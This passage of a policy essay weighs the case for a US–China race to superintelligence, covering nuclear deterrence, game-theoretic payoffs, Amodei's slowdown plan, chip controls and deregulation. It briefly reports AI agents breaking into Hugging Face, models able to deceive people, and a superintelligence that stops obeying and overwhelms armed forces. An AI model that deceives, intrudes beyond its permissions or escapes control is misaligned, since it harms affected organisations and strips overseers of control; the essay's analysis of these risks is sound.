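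So the United States would not need superintelligence to threaten most of China's arsenal, but it would need several improvements at once to threaten all of it. China has years to respond, and could build quieter submarines, more mobile launchers and more warning satellites. These estimates depend on assumptions about American surveillance and Chinese tactics that outsiders can't check.

A Chinese lead in AI would do much less to disarm the United States. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. Its submarines are probably the quietest in the world and can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific directly. China would have to find all of those at sea, far from its own bases, and has only about 600 warheads to use in a first strike. China therefore has more reason than the United States to fear that a rival's AI could defeat its nuclear deterrent,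 although it is usually Americans who cite this fear as a reason to race.

### How vulnerable countries might use AI

A country that fears a disarming strike may change how it controls its own weapons. Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has more reason than a confident one to automate its warning system, let lower-ranking officers fire, or launch before it is sure a warning is real. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to do this than the United States. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

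In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. An AI system might have judged the data better, but its developers would have had to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been no real missile attacks to learn from. Horowitz worries most about the early years of a new system, when officers may trust it too much. Later, officers may make the opposite mistake and ignore a reliable system that correctly identifies a false alarm.

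AI could also make nuclear forces safer. If it recognised a real launch sooner, leaders would have longer to think before responding. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them, so few would willingly hand the decision to respond to a machine.

Fear of a disarming strike can cause harm even if such a strike isn't possible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that as such strikes become more feasible, nuclear powers will move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. China is especially exposed to this pressure because its silos would be much more useful if it could launch their missiles on warning, and improving its warning system could be quicker than building a fleet of quiet submarines. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control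 nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests further agreements to keep people involved in early warning, because whoever makes the final decision may have only a few minutes to question the software's output.

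## Whether the premises justify racing

Suppose China could gain a lasting lead in AI and turn it into military power that the United States couldn't match. Racing would still make sense only if that outcome would be worse than the dangers of building AI faster, and if building faster would prevent it.

### How bad Chinese dominance would be

The worst possibility is a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, officials changed sides, the economy collapsed or a foreign army won. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people, but the government still needed people willing to use force on its orders.

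AI could remove each of these weaknesses. It could read everyone's messages without informers, control robots that obey every order, and run an economy with so few workers that strikes would achieve little. A government with a decisive military advantage would also have no foreign enemy to fear. If such a regime spread beyond China and lasted for centuries, it could rule more people than any dictatorship in history. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. Anthropic also makes a milder argument, that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules and norms for its use.

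China would need a decisive military advantage to rule other countries permanently, but a much smaller lead might be enough to win a war over Taiwan. Anyone who justifies racing as a way to prevent world tyranny should weight that harm by its probability, which is much lower than the probability of a Chinese lead.

An American lead also does little for people in China. Their government already uses AI to control them, and it can keep doing so with models several months behind the best.

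*The Manhattan Trap* raises a different objection, that an American superintelligence could end American democracy. If the system were powerful enough to defeat other countries' armed forces, the few people controlling it could also use it to carry out a coup at home. A race would make this more likely because the project would be hurried and secret, with little public oversight. This is a good reason to doubt that an American victory would keep democracy safe, but it doesn't make an American victory as bad for democracy as a Chinese one, since the United States would start with elections, independent courts and a free press, and China would not.

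### Comparing the two dangers

Racing pays only if the fall in the chance of Chinese dominance (p), multiplied by its harm (H), outweighs the rise in the chance of an AI catastrophe (q), multiplied by its harm (C):

p × H > q × C.

Suppose racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by five. Racing is then justified only if catastrophe is less than four times as bad as Chinese dominance.

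| Fall in the chance of Chinese dominance | Rise in the chance of catastrophe | Racing pays only if C is less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 1 point | 20 × H |
| 20 points | 5 points | 4 × H |
| 5 points | 5 points | H |
| 2 points | 5 points | 0.4 × H |

Racing can't reduce the chance that China would dominate by more than that chance would be if the United States didn't race. Someone who puts that chance at 5% can't use either of the first two rows, however bad Chinese rule would be.

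People also disagree about how much worse an AI catastrophe would be than Chinese rule. Chinese rule might be nearly as bad as human extinction if it were permanent and brutal enough, but if it might end after a century, extinction would be many times worse because nobody would be left to recover. The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that officials in an AI race will instead tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI.

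*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which a government would race. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. A Chinese superintelligence would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that cared only about its own survival would consider these outcomes equally bad, so it would build. But if an agreement with China cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would be safer holding back. Racing is therefore justified only if it is better than the best alternative, which is rarely to do nothing about China.

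### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Supporters of racing often treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view with the numbers below. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
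| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and both get 2.

People inside the companies reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to surpass him at his own speciality within about a year. Liu wrote that if he slowed his company's work, others would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and Anthropic thinks much the same about China.

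The alternative is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the other to leave. *The Manhattan Trap* uses these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
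| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. It should race only if it thinks China probably will. Let t be the chance that China holds back. For the United States, holding back is worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better when t is above one in nine, or about 11%.

The threshold is low because mutual restraint is assigned a value of 10, which nobody has measured. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. Inspections could still provide that confidence, because neither country wants to cheat while it can see that the other is complying.

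In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would still prefer to race after confirming that the other had stopped, so inspections help only if a country caught racing faces consequences. If inspectors caught a cheater early enough for the other country to catch up, for example, the cheater would end up with 2 instead of 4, and would have no reason to cheat. Severe economic sanctions could have the same effect.

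Which game the countries are in depends on whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* starts with the prisoner's dilemma and lowers two payoffs. The payoff when both countries race falls from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. Racing alone then has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

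With those numbers, racing is not strictly dominant, but there is still no scenario in which holding back does better. If the rival holds back, a country does equally well whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it does better by racing too. Any chance that the rival will race is therefore a reason to race. The case for restraint must rest on the paper's next point, that racing makes the rival more likely to race, or on a further fall in the value of winning alone.

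Leaders' beliefs about the dangers also matter. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the effort to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. A president who thinks the dangers are invented will act as if he is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if he is in a stag hunt.

### Why a race might defeat itself

The strongest reason to think that winning alone would be bad comes from the race argument's own premise that superintelligence would let the United States disarm China. If that is true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal its research, but that keeping them out might lead China to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.

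The paper considers three ways to avoid a war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but the construction, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might not start a war because it expects to win the race, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare time for safety.

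Rendall and colleagues take the danger of a preventive attack seriously but give reasons to doubt that one would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. It is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either government might take a similar risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

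The doubters have some historical support. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb. President Johnson's advisers decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Even a small added risk of war weakens the case for racing. In the example with a 20-point fall and a five-point rise, suppose that racing also raises the chance of war by four points, and that a war would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe. The expected harm from racing then grows from 0.05 × C to 0.07 × C, so racing is justified only if an AI catastrophe is less than about 2.9 times as bad as Chinese dominance, instead of four times.

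The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overwhelm the Chinese armed forces could also overwhelm the American ones if it stopped obeying. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get ahead of every rival, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

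Even obedient AI could serve a tyrant, provoke a preventive war, or disrupt society faster than institutions could adapt. People might also hand AI one decision after another because their competitors were doing so, until they had little control left.

This is a very good argument against trying to win outright, because the race becomes more dangerous as the advantage at stake grows. It is a weaker argument against keeping a modest lead. An AI advantage that helped China in a war over Taiwan, but left American nuclear forces intact, could be worth preventing and still be too small to provoke an attack on data centres.

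Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will keep both countries from racing. *Against racing to AGI* doubts this could last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country build dangerous AI without a huge data centre for anyone to attack. Better computer security might also leave missiles as the only credible threat.

### Spending a lead on safety

The usual reply, which Aschenbrenner made, is that the side in the lead has room to be cautious. Amodei developed this into a plan after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. By then he had also concluded that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

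His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments where the law now makes it hard to coordinate. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study that behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the claim that safety research needs ever more powerful models, because the better models that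 researchers needed now exist.

Under his plan, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which assumes that China keeps its pace. If China loses r months of progress because it has less American work to copy, a slowdown of s months turns a lead of L months into one of L − s + r. ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. If American companies keep developing models but wait six more months to release them, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the lead may hardly change. If the United States limits the companies' compute or their use of AI in research, it probably loses some but not all of its lead.

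Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks there is even more room. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese company's speed with under a third of its compute and use the rest for safety or for running models for customers.

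The American lead hasn't grown as fast as that estimate would suggest, presumably because Chinese companies copy so much. Parrack's argument therefore depends on protecting American research from spies, and he thinks a slower pace would give companies time to do that. He also points out that rushing causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved.

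Countries have not often used a lead in this way. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. The United States tested two more bombs the next month, during the talks, and never slowed its programme.

AI companies have a mixed record. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never supplied the compute. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 while selected organisations repaired their software. That delayed a release but didn't slow research. Anthropic has promised to take only one step of Amodei's plan alone, which is to admit outside evaluators, and that doesn't require it to slow down either.

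Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of AI development could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, responded favourably to the plan, which they would have less reason to do if it helped only Anthropic. Karpf's objection is best read as a case for governments setting the limits.

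### Which policies the argument supports

A country can preserve a lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down, and these have different effects on safety.

| Policy | Effect on the lead | Effect on the danger from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls | Slow China down | Could buy time for safety, but may provoke China |
| Better security at AI companies | Makes copying harder | Lower, because thieves get fewer dangerous models |
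| Faster military adoption | Puts existing models to use sooner | More mistakes if testing is poor |
| Subsidies | Depends on what they pay for | Depends on what they pay for |
| Lighter regulation | Speeds American companies up, probably only a little | Higher if it removes useful safeguards |

Chip controls fit the race argument best. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wants Washington to act against smuggling and the use of data centres outside China. Amodei thinks such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. If he is right, they would give American companies more time to be careful and a reason not to hurry.

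Controls also have drawbacks. KPBS reported that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach could lead to conflict and prevent a global agreement on AI safety. It will be hard to get China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

Whether the controls are worth these drawbacks depends partly on timing. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for assuming that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only what happens before then will matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If the decisive period is the next two years, the controls will probably work throughout it, but if it is 15 years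 away, they may have encouraged China to build its own chip industry in time.

The case for military adoption of AI requires weaker assumptions than the case for racing. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's best chance in the race is to put slightly worse AI into robots, drones and missile systems while better American models sit in data centres. The US can address this by using its existing models well. But the bombing of the school in Minab showed that armed forces can adopt AI faster than they learn to check it.

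The case for subsidies is strongest where companies would otherwise spend too little. Private investors already pay for enormous data centres. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, argues that AI companies are not on track to protect their models from a hostile government and would probably need help. Public money would do more to preserve a lead if it went to this security work rather than to another training run.

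### The case for deregulation

Politicians cite China most often to defend lighter regulation, which is also the policy with the weakest support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill. Supporters said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

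The ban didn't fit the argument for it. A race that will be over within a few years doesn't require a ten-year ban, and a few months of extra speed at the start matter much less if the race will go on for decades.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three assumptions behind it: that the extra speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the lead makes a country safer even without the safeguards it gave up.

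On the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps can be misleading, but measurements of the gap in months also suggest that leads are short. On the second, he argues that well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. On the third, he argues that removing safeguards makes it easier for enemies and criminals to use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and eventually biological weapons. This is his best point, because anyone can misuse an American model, including China.

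The delay from safety rules also looks small next to the American advantage in compute. Astral Codex Ten considers it so small that it is unclear whether safety measures would help or hurt the United States in the race. If each doubling of compute saves about 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, a law that made companies use 5% of their compute for safety tests would delay them by roughly a week. A law that took half of their compute would delay them by over three months, so this argument does not justify every possible rule.

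China also regulates its AI companies, so American companies would not be the only ones with rules to follow. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, partly to help its industry, but it kept mandatory security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of content.

### Restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow AI down. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

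The agreement doesn't limit how fast the companies can build, and it doesn't require anyone to punish a company that breaks its word. But it is evidence against the claim that any safeguard would let China win. The Trump administration has made that claim more than anyone, yet it accepted outside audits without asking China to accept them too.

The meetings between Trump and Xi in May and September produced less. Trump took the chief executive of Nvidia to the first, and Nvidia wants to sell China more of the chips that are supposed to decide the race. The planned hotline for AI incidents could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, so both could want the hotline even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

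According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei describes a range of more ambitious agreements. The easiest would ban a few dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, or limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder, because a country that cheated could gain so much. He would accept an agreement only if the two sides could verify it thoroughly, or if cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage.

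Verification is difficult because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and when the technology isn't built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. The paper argues that a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because satellites could see the exceptionally large data centres it would need, and nobody would yet depend on its product.

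That was more convincing in 2024, when the paper came out, than it is now. AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve their customers, and satellite images can't show which of these a data centre is doing. Inspectors would need to enter the buildings or rely on chips that record how they are used. If the auditors under the White House accord learn to check how companies train their models without revealing trade secrets, the US and Chinese governments could use some of the same methods on each other.
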